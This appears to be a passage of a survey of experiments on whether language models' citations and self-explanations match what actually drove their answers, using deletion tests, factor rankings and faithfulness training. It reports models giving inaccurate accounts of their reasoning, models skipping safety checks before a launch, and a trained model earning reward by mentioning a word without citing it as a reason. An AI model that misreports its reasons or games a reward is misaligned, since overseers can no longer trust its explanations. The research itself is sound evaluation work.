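Terrenzi and colleagues removed all the cited entities together. Faizan and Alharthi's system, ProvenAI, removes each retrieved document separately, whether or not the model cited it. They ran it on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, another multi-hop dataset, whose makers marked the articles that support each answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, received ten documents per question and could cite at most two.

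ProvenAI scores the citations by comparing their titles with those of the marked articles. Precision P is the share of cited titles that match a marked one, and recall R is the share of marked titles that the model cited. The citation score combines them:

citation score = 2PR / (P + R)

If the makers marked two articles and the model cites only one of them, P is 1, R is ½ and the score is about 0.67. Titles that match only partly can count, so "Ed Wood" matches "Ed Wood (film)", a different article, because the titles share two of their three distinct words. Requiring exact titles gave the same average.

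The average citation score was 0.72, but the model answered only 54% of the questions correctly. Faizan and Alharthi take this as evidence that good citations don't guarantee good answers. That is reasonable, but neither figure involves deleting documents, because they switched off the influence test for the full run. The test would have needed 11 runs of the model for each question, or about 81,000 in all. Their only evidence that citation and influence differ comes from the question about Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, where seven uncited documents reached the cut-off for influence and one cited document did not.

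The influence score for a document is

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citation list

Each change is 1 minus the overlap, which is the number of items the two versions share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Removing a cited document automatically affects the second term, which compares citations. If the model first cites two documents, then repeats its answer word for word after one is removed and cites only the other, the score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.1. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) warns that removing a source can remove its citation without changing the information in the answer.

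The scores in that example average 0.97, so the change in the answer's words must have averaged about 0.96 or more, even if every citation list changed completely. The new answers therefore shared almost no words with the original, whichever document was missing. It would be strange if ten different documents each had that much influence on a question about two people's nationality. The answers may have changed only in form, for example between "yes" and "both men were American", which have no words in common.

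Faizan and Alharthi use the median score as the cut-off for counting a document as influential, unless the median falls below a fixed minimum. At least five of the ten documents always reach the median, and the model can cite only two, so at least three uncited documents will count as influential whenever the median is the cut-off. A fixed cut-off based on control deletions would avoid this problem.

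Even with better measurement, deleting passages one at a time isn't a good guide to where an answer came from. Abbas and colleagues also used this method to separate claims that followed an edited passage from claims that kept their original value. ContextCite did no better than chance on the same task. Deleting single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting the whole context scored somewhat higher, between 0.62 and 0.75.

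The four larger models tested cited a source about as often when they seemed to be answering from memory as when they followed the edited passages, so the presence of a citation doesn't help tell the two apart either. Between 89% and 100% of the claims that kept their original value carried a citation, compared with 93% to 98% of the claims that followed the edited passages.

### Pages that guide a search

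When an agent searches several times, an early passage can affect the answer by changing what the agent searches for next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first finds a passage saying that Linda Lingle was the sixth governor, then searches for her name and finds the party. The first passage doesn't mention a party, so a system that scores each passage by whether it answers the question would rate it as useless. If the agent cites only the second passage, the citation is accurate but omits the passage that led the agent to it.

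According to the paper, the agent also read at the first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. This complicates the example a little, because if that fact came from another passage, the agent could have got the name from there as well.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran an agent on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They deleted each passage it had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run, which gave 23,322 comparisons. They scored each passage by whether its removal worsened the answer, made the next search less successful or made the agent take more turns. For the typical passage, all three effects were zero. About 36% of the passages had a positive combined score but did not help a separate model given only the question and that passage.

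That figure probably overstates how many passages mattered. Answers were slightly better on average after a deletion, so gains in some runs outweighed losses in others. One would expect this if almost any change to the context can change the course of a search, which would also give many passages a positive score by chance.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is better. Names that were more common in the relevant passages than in the irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. This is a correlation, but it fits the Lingle example, in which the agent needs a name before it can search for it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues required the agent to cite documents but did not compare cited with uncited ones. Their study shows how a citation list could omit an influential page, but not how often this happens.

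*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that three tool-using agents still acted in about half of their runs after the experimenters withheld a decisive record.

### Commercial search assistants

Commercial AI assistants typically retrieve many more pages than they cite. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model with web search. It consulted about 26 pages per question and cited 3. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded what the ChatGPT website retrieved in several settings. GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 pages per run and cited between 6 and 7, while GPT-5.4 Thinking retrieved about 74 and cited about 8. Neither study deleted any pages, so they don't show whether the uncited pages affected the answers.

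Chen and Koudas do have one result that suggests citations leave out something that contributed to the answer. Of the brands that the model named and the question had not mentioned, 46% were not named on any cited page. They attribute this largely to the model's memory. At equal support from the cited pages, the odds of the model naming a brand were 5.8 times higher if it also recommended that brand without searching. Some of the names could instead have come from pages that the model retrieved but did not cite.

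Outsiders can't easily run a deletion test on a live assistant, because they can't hold the rest of the context fixed. When Chen and Koudas sent the same question twice in one day, the model's search queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the pages it cited by 15%. If a tester blocked one page and reran the question, most of the other sources might change too. The tester also needs a complete record of what the model read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found signs that the logs of an older model, GPT-4o, listed only the pages it cited.

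Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, avoided the first problem by reusing a saved search. They let a GPT-5.4 agent search the web and saved the entire conversation, including the text of the pages. They then changed one detail in it and had the model regenerate only the final answer. They changed the order and layout of documents, but a tester could delete a cited document in the same way.

Such a test would need many repetitions. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical conversations, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a particular document changed. The number of citations is also a poor measure of how much a document contributed to an answer. A document rewritten with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer than a prose version designed to contain the same facts, but the total number of citations did not rise.

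Freezing the search also limits what the test can detect. If a tester deletes the passage that identifies Lingle but keeps the agent's later search for that name, the name is still in the conversation. The test then measures only the passage's effect on the writing of the final answer. Replaying the run from the point of deletion, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did, includes the passage's effect on later searches. However, the new searches may return different pages, so the sources behind the two final answers may differ by more than the deleted passage.

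## Experiments that alter the factors a model says decided its answer

A model can also name parts of the question as the basis of its answer, such as a word in a film review or the age of a client. These claims are easier to test than citations of web pages, because the tester knows the model's entire input and there are no search results that could change between runs. If the client is invented, the model also can't have learned the client's age in training.

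### Removing the words a model lists

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested five open chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. For a film review, the procedure was as follows:

1. Ask the model whether the review is positive, negative, neutral or "unknown".
2. Ask it to list the most important words, such that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
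3. Replace those words with a marker that shows something is missing.
4. Ask the original question again in a new session.

The list passes if the model now answers "unknown". In one variation, the model itself redacts the words. In another, called a counterfactual explanation, the model edits the review to reverse its own answer, and the explanation passes if the answer flips. Madsen and colleagues call these self-consistency checks, and ran them only on inputs the model had classified correctly.

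No type of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best with counterfactuals, Mistral with word lists and the larger Falcon model with redaction. The larger Llama 2 model's word lists worked only on two other tasks, one about whether one text implies another and one about simple stories. Rewording the instructions made little difference. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

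The word-list check is strict. If a review calls a film awful, dull and badly acted, a list of only "awful" and "dull" fails, even if "awful" decided the original answer. The failure still counts against the claim the model was asked to make, that the listed words were jointly necessary.

The counterfactual check can be too lenient. In one example, Llama 2 was asked to turn a negative review of a Ned Kelly film positive with as few edits as possible, but it rewrote the whole review as a rave. The new version was classified as positive, so the explanation passed, even though a complete rewrite doesn't show which words had made the original negative. Madsen and colleagues also point out that a model would pass without any access to its own workings if it imitated people well enough, both in classifying a text and in editing it.

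Larger models have since become much better at the counterfactual check. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran it on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. On film reviews, the share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across both of their tasks, each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Some of the increase may reflect better editing, since a small model could identify the words that mattered and still fail to write a convincing replacement.

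In one condition, Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to list the words that decided its answer and then change only those words. The model more often edited words that human annotators had marked as important, but its edits changed the answer 63% of the time on average, against 62% without the list. For the three largest Qwen models, this rate dropped on both tasks. Listing the words first therefore made the explanations look more sensible to people, but did not make them much better guides to the model's behaviour.

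### Choosing an adviser and scoring risk

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY ran a similar test on commercial models in two invented tasks of 100 cases each. In the adviser task, a model read a client profile with 18 fields, such as age, financial goals and investible assets, and chose one of 13 financial advisers. In the risk task, it scored a prompt's risk from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity or requests for illegal advice.

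Each model gave its decision and ranked the three factors that had most influenced that decision, choosing from a fixed list. Pawar and colleagues had first let models name factors in their own words, but about nine in ten entries changed when they asked again, partly because the models reworded the same factors. With the fixed list, about a quarter still changed.

To measure necessity in the adviser task, the researchers replaced one field with the most different value available. They moved an age or income to the opposite end of its scale, changed a yes to a no, and replaced free text with the alternative that shared the fewest words with it. In the risk task, they deleted the passage. To measure sufficiency, they kept one field and marked the other 17 as unknown, or kept one risky passage and deleted the others. They ran each altered input three times and counted any change of adviser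 and any change in score, even of one point.

They then compared the model's ranking with the measured scores, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if they are reversed and 0 on average if they are unrelated. With three factors and no ties, swapping two adjacent factors gives 0.5.

| Model | Adviser, necessity | Adviser, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
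|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
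| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

The rankings contained some information, but they were often wrong. The question itself may explain some of the errors in the adviser task. The instructions told the model to consider both whether changing a factor would change the outcome (necessity) and whether that factor alone would determine it (sufficiency). Ordering the named factors by necessity and by sufficiency gave rankings that correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, so a single ranking could not have matched both closely.

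Models also failed to name some factors that scored highly. In the adviser task, at least one unnamed factor scored higher than the weakest named one in 57.6% of responses for necessity and 58.1% for sufficiency. In the risk task, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%, partly because there was less to leave out. If a prompt has only three risky passages, a model can omit one only by naming a category that the prompt doesn't contain.

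The adviser figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. They compare the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed factors with the lowest-scoring of three named ones, and each score is based on only three runs. An unnamed factor that scored high by luck, or a named one that scored low by luck, would count as an omission. The models often did not name the most influential factors, but the three they named were influential. Their average necessity was 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 for the three highest-scoring unnamed factors, even though Pawar and colleagues selected the unnamed ones by their scores.

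In the risk task, when a prompt contained an attempt to bypass a model's safety rules, the models named that factor most often. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the score more by both measures. Someone who read only the explanations would misjudge which risks most affected the scores.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From thousands of these choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. They then used these weights to infer which attribute had driven the model's choices in new cases, rather than picking the rival factor by its test score. The attribute the model named matched the inferred one 61% of the time. Mismatches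 were more common when the two leading attributes had similar weight.

In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the inferred one, Freedman and Toni removed each in turn. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. When they repeated the same problem with the options and attributes in different orders, two runs gave the same choice only 73% of the time, so ordinary variation could account for much of the 36.0%. The gap between the two figures is better evidence than the lower figure alone, and it suggests that the models named a less influential attribute in many of these cases.

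### Blanks, opposites and near matches

Pawar and colleagues also compared two kinds of edit, replacing a value with its opposite and marking it as unknown, using Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 in the adviser task. With opposites, the average necessity of the first-, second- and third-ranked factors was 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322. With values marked as unknown, it was 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254. Necessity fell with rank under both edits, but opposites changed more decisions.

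One would expect this, because an opposite value adds new information as well as removing the old. Suppose a model chooses an adviser for a 35-year-old because of the client's business, not age. If a tester changes the age to 80, the model may switch to a retirement specialist. Age would then score as necessary, although being 35 had not contributed to the original choice. Leaving the age blank avoids this problem but creates another, because the model may treat a client with a missing age as unusual. The blank is closer to the deletion test for checking whether a named fact led to an answer.

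Another version of the experiment replaced factors with near matches, such as the next age band or a differently worded passage from the same risk category. This reduced the necessity of the top-ranked factor from 0.573 to 0.412 in the adviser task and from 0.706 to 0.311 in the risk task. In the risk task, the three ranks became almost equal, at 0.311, 0.331 and 0.307.

The near matches in the risk task can serve as a rough control. If a model scores a prompt highly because it contains a harmful request, a different harmful request should usually get the same score. But about 31% of scores changed, so some of the changes after a deletion may also have had little to do with the category. Across all eight configurations, deleting the third-ranked passage changed the score only 22% of the time, though this figure and the 31% come from different sets of models and cases.

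Pawar and colleagues do not report how often a decision changed when they reran an unedited input. They set the models to pick the most likely output each time, which reduces variation but may not remove it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are poorly suited to self-explanations, partly because a model can give different outputs for the same input, and removing a comma can change its answer.

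### More reasoning effort

When GPT-5.4 reasoned for longer, it left fewer strong factors out of its top three. In the adviser task, an unnamed factor had a higher sufficiency score than the weakest named one in 76% of responses without reasoning, and in 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In the risk task, the share fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The order of the named factors improved less steadily. In the adviser task, its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then dropped to 0.353 at high effort.

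*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different test, in which other models predict a model's answers with and without its explanations, and found limited gains from more reasoning. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These results are compatible with those of Pawar and colleagues, because an incomplete and badly ordered list of factors can still help someone predict what the model will do.

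### Reasons for skipping a safety check

A model that explains its decision in sentences has more room to mention whatever mattered than one choosing from a list of factors. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models to act as someone deciding whether to launch an AI system, such as an assistant for emergency triage. The model could inspect safety evidence, often for a deduction of points, or launch without it. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling scored zero. The model gave its decision and three to five sentences of reasoning.

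Tafveez then changed one feature of a scenario at a time. Most edits applied to cases where the model had skipped the check, and should have made it inspect. The other edit applied to cases where the model had inspected, found a problem and launched anyway, perhaps after a partial fix. This edit made the problem harder to fix, which should have made the model halt the launch.

| Edit | Decisions that changed as expected | New explanations that mentioned the edited feature |
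|---|---|---|
| Make the check free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Make the possible problem more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| Raise the chance of a problem to 70% | 9–66% | 92–97% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Remove the duty to fix any problem found | 0–64% | Often not mentioned |
| Offer a named report instead of general records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| Make a known problem harder to fix | 100% | 100% |

The ranges cover all four models, except the range for removing the duty, which leaves out Claude Opus 4.8 because it had no suitable cases. Tafveez chose cases where an edit could plausibly matter, so the percentages show that a feature can change a decision but not how often it does.

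A separate model also sorted the original explanations by type. When a model had explained skipping by weighing drawbacks against benefits, the edits changed the decision as expected in 59% of cases for OpenAI's o3, 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 74% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. This is weak support for the explanations, because almost all explanations for skipping were this type, so the label did little to predict which cases would change or which edit would change them.

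The clearest mismatch is the named report, which changed about half to four-fifths of the decisions but often went unmentioned. Tafveez also had to reword the information about probability and severity to fit, so the comparison does not completely isolate the report's effect. The missing mentions of the duty to fix problems are weaker evidence of a mismatch, because a model that is given only the edited scenario has little reason to mention a duty that is no longer in it.

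Tafveez also counts it as a failure when a model mentions probability but keeps its decision after the probability rises. Whether it is one depends on how often a problem would make the launch fail. If every problem did, then at a 70% chance of a problem, inspecting would save 0.7 × 150 = 105 points on average. That is more than the highest stated cost of 60, so a model that did this calculation should inspect. But the scenarios don't include the share of problems that lead to failure. If it is less than about three-quarters, and the only choices after inspecting are to launch or cancel, skipping a 60-point check still gives a better score on average. A model could therefore have considered the probability, mentioned it accurately and still skipped the check.

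### Training models to name what influenced them

Two studies trained models to give more accurate explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used worked examples instead of a reward. They masked each word in turn, found the word whose masking most reduced the probability of the model's answer, and trained the model to give that word as its explanation. They built similar examples for redaction and counterfactual explanations, then tested two older models, Tulu 2 7B and 13B, on three classification tasks.

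The share of explanations that passed rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and explanation type. When the 13B model classified the sentiment of social media posts, the pass rate rose from 14% to 26% for its one-word explanations and from 30% to 60% for its counterfactuals. Most posts contain enough other clues that deleting any single word doesn't change the answer, so even a model with perfect knowledge of its own behaviour could not have scored much higher on one-word explanations. The one-word training examples passed only about 30% of the time for this model.

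Training on one task improved scores on other tasks mainly when the explanations were word lists. After training on sentiment, the 13B model's score rose by 7 percentage points on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and by 4 on sorting news by topic. Training on one type of explanation often helped with the other types too.

Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of task accuracy, but their figures include some large drops. Training on word lists reduced the 13B model's accuracy on news topics from 82% to 60%. A less certain model might change its answer more easily whichever word is removed, which would raise the scores even if its explanations were no better. Removing random words before and after training would test this. Accuracy on sentiment rose after the same type of training, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the higher scores on that task.

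Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. They added a random word or someone's opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is C, to a question. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an addition that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not. Half of the additions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them would have done no better than guessing.

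The measure is the correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

| Addition and model | Training tasks, before | Training tasks, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Random word, Qwen3 8B | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Opinion, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
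| Opinion, Qwen3 8B | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The scores on the training tasks come from questions held back from training. Training on opinions carried over strongly to other tasks for Qwen and partly for Llama, while training on random words barely carried over. Training on one kind of addition also carried over little to the other.

The influence of an opinion may be easier for a model to report than that of a random word, because the model can often infer it from the text. The opinions always suggested a wrong answer, so a model that gave the same answer was probably influenced by the opinion. A model could learn to mention the opinion whenever the two answers match, but there is no such rule for a random word.

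A model can also mention a factor without saying that it influenced the answer. In one example, adding the odd word "tutorially" to an option made Llama choose a different option. The trained model earned the reward for writing that a character would not worry about being organised in a "tutorially" fashion, which uses the word but does not present it as a reason for the choice.

Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge that they determined influence from the model's decisions before training, so an addition that swayed the original model may not sway the trained one. They generated each explanation in a separate step, after showing the model its decision. The training therefore rewards a model for correctly working out afterwards what changed its answer, and doesn't require the explanation to play any part in reaching that answer.

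## Experiments that delete evidence marked by annotators

In many question-answering datasets, annotators have marked the passages or sentences that support each answer. An experimenter can delete this evidence whether or not the model cites anything, so the same deletions can be used to test every model on thousands of questions. The experimenter also knows in advance which evidence should matter, without relying on the model's citations.

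The drawback is that the model may not have claimed to use the evidence that annotators marked. Suppose they marked passages A and B, and the model answers correctly but cites only A. If deleting B doesn't change the answer, the annotators were wrong to think that this model needed B. The unchanged answer is evidence about the dataset's assumptions, and it bears on the model's honesty only if the model also cited the deleted passage.

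### How often models need the marked evidence

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan et al., 2026) tested whether DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max need every marked step of a multi-hop question. It used HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, in which each question links two to four single-fact questions. It deleted one marked paragraph at a time in MuSiQue, and the marked sentences from one article at a time in the other two datasets.

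Their measure is the Behavioral Necessity Rate, or BNR. It covers only the questions that a model answers correctly with the full context:

BNR = average over those questions of (removals that make the model's answer wrong ÷ removals tested)

Suppose a model gets two questions right. The first has two steps, and removing one of them, but not the other, makes the answer wrong, so it scores ½. The second has four steps, and only one removal makes the answer wrong, so it scores ¼. The BNR is the average of the two scores, 37.5%. Averaging by question keeps long chains from counting more than short ones.

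Tao and colleagues ran the same test on two datasets that add false chains of facts leading to wrong answers. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | BNR | Correct with full context | Correct with other text removed | Correct with one marked item removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
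| FalseCoTQA (false chains) | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors (false chains) | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On the three ordinary datasets, the models still gave the right answer after roughly three-quarters to five-sixths of the deletions. The control deletions left accuracy almost unchanged. The marked evidence therefore mattered more than other text, but most individual pieces of it were not necessary for a right answer.

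MuSiQue allows a closer comparison, because Tao and colleagues followed only the answers that were correct at the start. Between 73% and 76% of these survived the deletion of a marked paragraph, and 97% to 98% survived a control deletion. The loss specific to the marked evidence was therefore about 21 to 23 percentage points, a little less than one would infer from the BNR.

Answers survived less often in the experiment by Terrenzi and colleagues on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the basic agent kept only 6 of its 19 correct answers after losing what it had cited. Terrenzi and colleagues removed all the cited entities together, whereas Tao and colleagues removed one item at a time. Tao and colleagues also kept questions that the model could answer closed-book, which the 2WikiMultiHopQA experiment left out. Both differences should make answers survive more often in Tao and colleagues' newer test.

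Most of Tao and colleagues' figures come from one run with the evidence and one without it, so some changes in the answers will be due to chance. The average rate over hundreds of questions should be more reliable than the result for any one question.

They also tried deletion without annotations on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. In each of three runs, they removed a random continuous fifth of the document. If an answer depended on one short stretch of text, that stretch would remain in each run with probability 0.8, so the answer would survive all three runs with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. Of the correct answers, 75% to 82% survived. Lucky guesses don't fully explain the gap. With four options, a model that guessed whenever the text was missing would be right in each run with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × ¼ = 0.85, and in all three with probability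 of about 61%. Many of these answers probably had support in more than one place, or needed no support from the document.

### Rebuilding questions so that every step matters

Tao and colleagues then rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions to close off other ways of reaching the answer. They made three kinds of change.

- They gave the people, places and works in the question new names, and inserted matching facts into the passages. The relations between them stayed the same.
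- They split some facts in two. Instead of stating that a manuscript is on display at a museum, the text might list the manuscript as entry E7 in a catalogue, then name the museum that displays entry E7.
- They added competing paths, complete chains of similar facts that lead to a different answer.

In their example of a competing path, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum, and his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. Suppose a model is asked which museum displays the manuscript by Hale's son. If the text left out the nephew and his manuscript, the model could still answer "Harbor Museum" after a tester deleted the sentence saying the son wrote *Winter Letters*, because no other museum would be mentioned. When the text includes them, the model has to know who wrote which manuscript.

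These changes raised the BNR on MuSiQue from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rewritten questions correctly. The increase was almost the same, 67 to 70 points, among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions doesn't explain it.

In general, the models lose correct answers somewhat more easily on the rewritten questions. After control deletions, they lost 7% to 10% of their correct answers, compared with 2% to 3% on the original questions. Even so, the share of correct answers they kept was 84 to 87 percentage points higher after a control deletion than after the deletion of a marked paragraph.

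When the questions leave few other ways to reach the answer, deletion detects the dependence on the evidence almost every time. The low rates on ordinary datasets are therefore unlikely to mean that deleting text is too weak an intervention.

Rewriting had a similar effect on 81 questions from FRAMES, a dataset that links each question to Wikipedia articles, where the rate rose from 7–8% to 89–90%. The starting rate may have been low partly because, for the original questions, Tao and colleagues deleted a quoted passage and other text that closely matched it but left the rest of the articles in place. The models could also have known much of Wikipedia from training. In a set of 216 questions with invented chains of facts scattered through long documents, the rate was 96–98%, but the models answered only 27–41% of those questions correctly.

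### How much of the change came from blocking memory

Tao and colleagues tested several versions of 80 MuSiQue questions to separate the effects of the changes. They excluded seven questions that were faulty or had faulty reference answers. One was "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" All nine models answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which is true, but the dataset's only accepted answer was Ahmad Shah Qajar.

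They compared two types of competing path. A strict path departs from the question only at the step under test, while a flexible path can depart there or at a later step. The table gives average percentages over the same three models for the remaining 73 questions.

| Version of the questions | Correct with full context | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| New names and split facts | 93.0 | 57.9 |
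| New names, split facts and flexible paths | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| New names, split facts and strict paths | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| All changes | 82.8 | 91.3 |

The rate rose by 68 points in total. New names and split facts together account for 34.6 points, and competing paths account for the other 33.4. Tao and colleagues did not test new names without split facts, so they have no separate figure for blocking memory.

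Split facts probably added little to the 34.6 points. The halves of a split fact usually go into the same paragraph, and this test deleted whole paragraphs, so it would remove both halves together. New names probably did more, by blocking the model's memory and by making some copies of the evidence in the context useless. The original passages stayed in the context under their old names, so if one of them repeated a fact required for the answer, the repetition no longer helped because it was about someone else.

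The 57.9% rate also means that, with new names and no competing paths, the models still answered correctly after 42% of the removals. Memory probably doesn't explain these answers, which leaves surface cues, guesses and inference from the remaining text. In the original versions, the models answered correctly after 77% of the removals. If the same cues were available there, more than half of those answers could have survived without memory.

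The order of the changes matters too. Plausible Distractors adds false chains to HotpotQA questions without the renaming that Tao and colleagues used, and its rate was 48.9%, against 16.6% for ordinary HotpotQA questions. The two samples contain different questions, but the gap suggests that false chains can raise the rate considerably even when the model can draw on memory. If Tao and colleagues had added competing paths before changing the names, they might have attributed more of the effect to the paths.

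When a question has a competing path, deleting evidence also leaves the model with a tempting wrong answer. Once the sentence about Evan Hale's son is gone, the remaining text points to West Museum. Models sometimes chose such answers even with all the evidence in place. On the full set of rewritten questions, competing paths accounted for 64% to 70% of the models' mistakes. The rewritten questions are therefore a good test of whether a model can combine facts, but the 94.4% doesn't measure how often models needed the evidence in the original questions.

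### Removing, replacing and duplicating one passage

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, used an approach partway between deleting annotated evidence and deleting cited evidence. Their models received five passages, answered from them, and listed the ones they had used. Where possible, Jain and Vedam then chose a listed passage from an article the annotators had marked. They removed it, replaced it with a passage that did not support the answer, or added a second copy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

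| Context | HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B (200 questions) | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen-3 8B (100) | HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| Passage removed | 28.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| Passage replaced | 27.0 | 37.0 | 49.0 |
| Passage duplicated | 58.5 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

Removing the passage and replacing it lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Replacement keeps the number of passages the same, so the drop can't be due to a shorter context. In a separate run with no passages, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Losing one well-chosen passage therefore removed most of the benefit of having any passages.

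On HotpotQA, removal reduced the number of correct answers by about half for Qwen-3 8B and by 30% for GPT-5.2, well above the 16.6% that Tao and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Jain and Vedam targeted passages that the models had listed as used. The drops may also be larger because they removed whole passages instead of selected sentences and supplied only five passages, and because Qwen-3 8B is small and probably memorized less in training. A fair test would compare removing listed passages with removing unlisted ones from the same marked evidence, using the same model and questions.

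Jain and Vedam also measured how much a model's reported behaviour changed:

change = 0.5 × change in the list of passages used + 0.3 if the answer changed + 0.2 × change in stated confidence

For Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA, the average was 0.63 after a removal and 0.07 after a duplication. Part of the change after a removal is automatic, as with ProvenAI's influence score, because the model can no longer list the missing passage.

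### Removing two supports together

For 51 HotpotQA questions, the five passages included at least two that the annotators had marked. Jain and Vedam removed two of the marked passages, first separately and then together. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing one lowered the average F1 by 0.205, removing the other by 0.186, and removing both by 0.493.

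The joint loss of 0.493 is larger than the sum of the two separate losses, 0.205 + 0.186 = 0.391. For these averages, the interaction score from the earlier two-passage example is 0.391 − 0.493 = −0.102. As in that example, the negative score suggests redundancy.

In 7 of the 51 questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did not change the answer, but removing both made the model fail. Jain and Vedam call this a complementary pattern and describe the two passages as jointly necessary. The pattern is redundancy, since a model that needed both passages would have failed after losing either one. In their example, they treat articles on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles* as both required to answer a question about a book series. The model gave the same answer with either article missing and named a different series only when both were gone.

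But redundancy was not typical of the whole sample. For each question, Jain and Vedam also compared removing both passages with removing only the one whose loss did more damage. On average, removing both lowered F1 by only 0.046 more. It did extra harm in about a fifth of the questions. In most of the others, removing the more important passage alone did as much damage as removing both.

Allchin tested redundancy in a more controlled setting, using small models trained on artificial records. When one record held the answer, hiding it changed the model's answer in 98% of cases, and hiding a random record never did. Allchin then gave the models two separate chains of three records. Either chain led to the answer, so no single record was necessary, and hiding one whole chain still left the other available.

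Four models answered 82% to 100% of these questions correctly. In 90% of the examples for one of these models and 99% for another, deleting any single record lowered the log probability of the right answer by less than 0.25, which means the probability fell by less than about 22%. A tester who deleted one record at a time would have concluded that all six records were unnecessary, although the model needed one complete chain to follow the intended route.

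Allchin's search for the smallest set of records that preserved the answer did not solve the problem. The sets averaged 1.5 records because the models could again copy a visible value.

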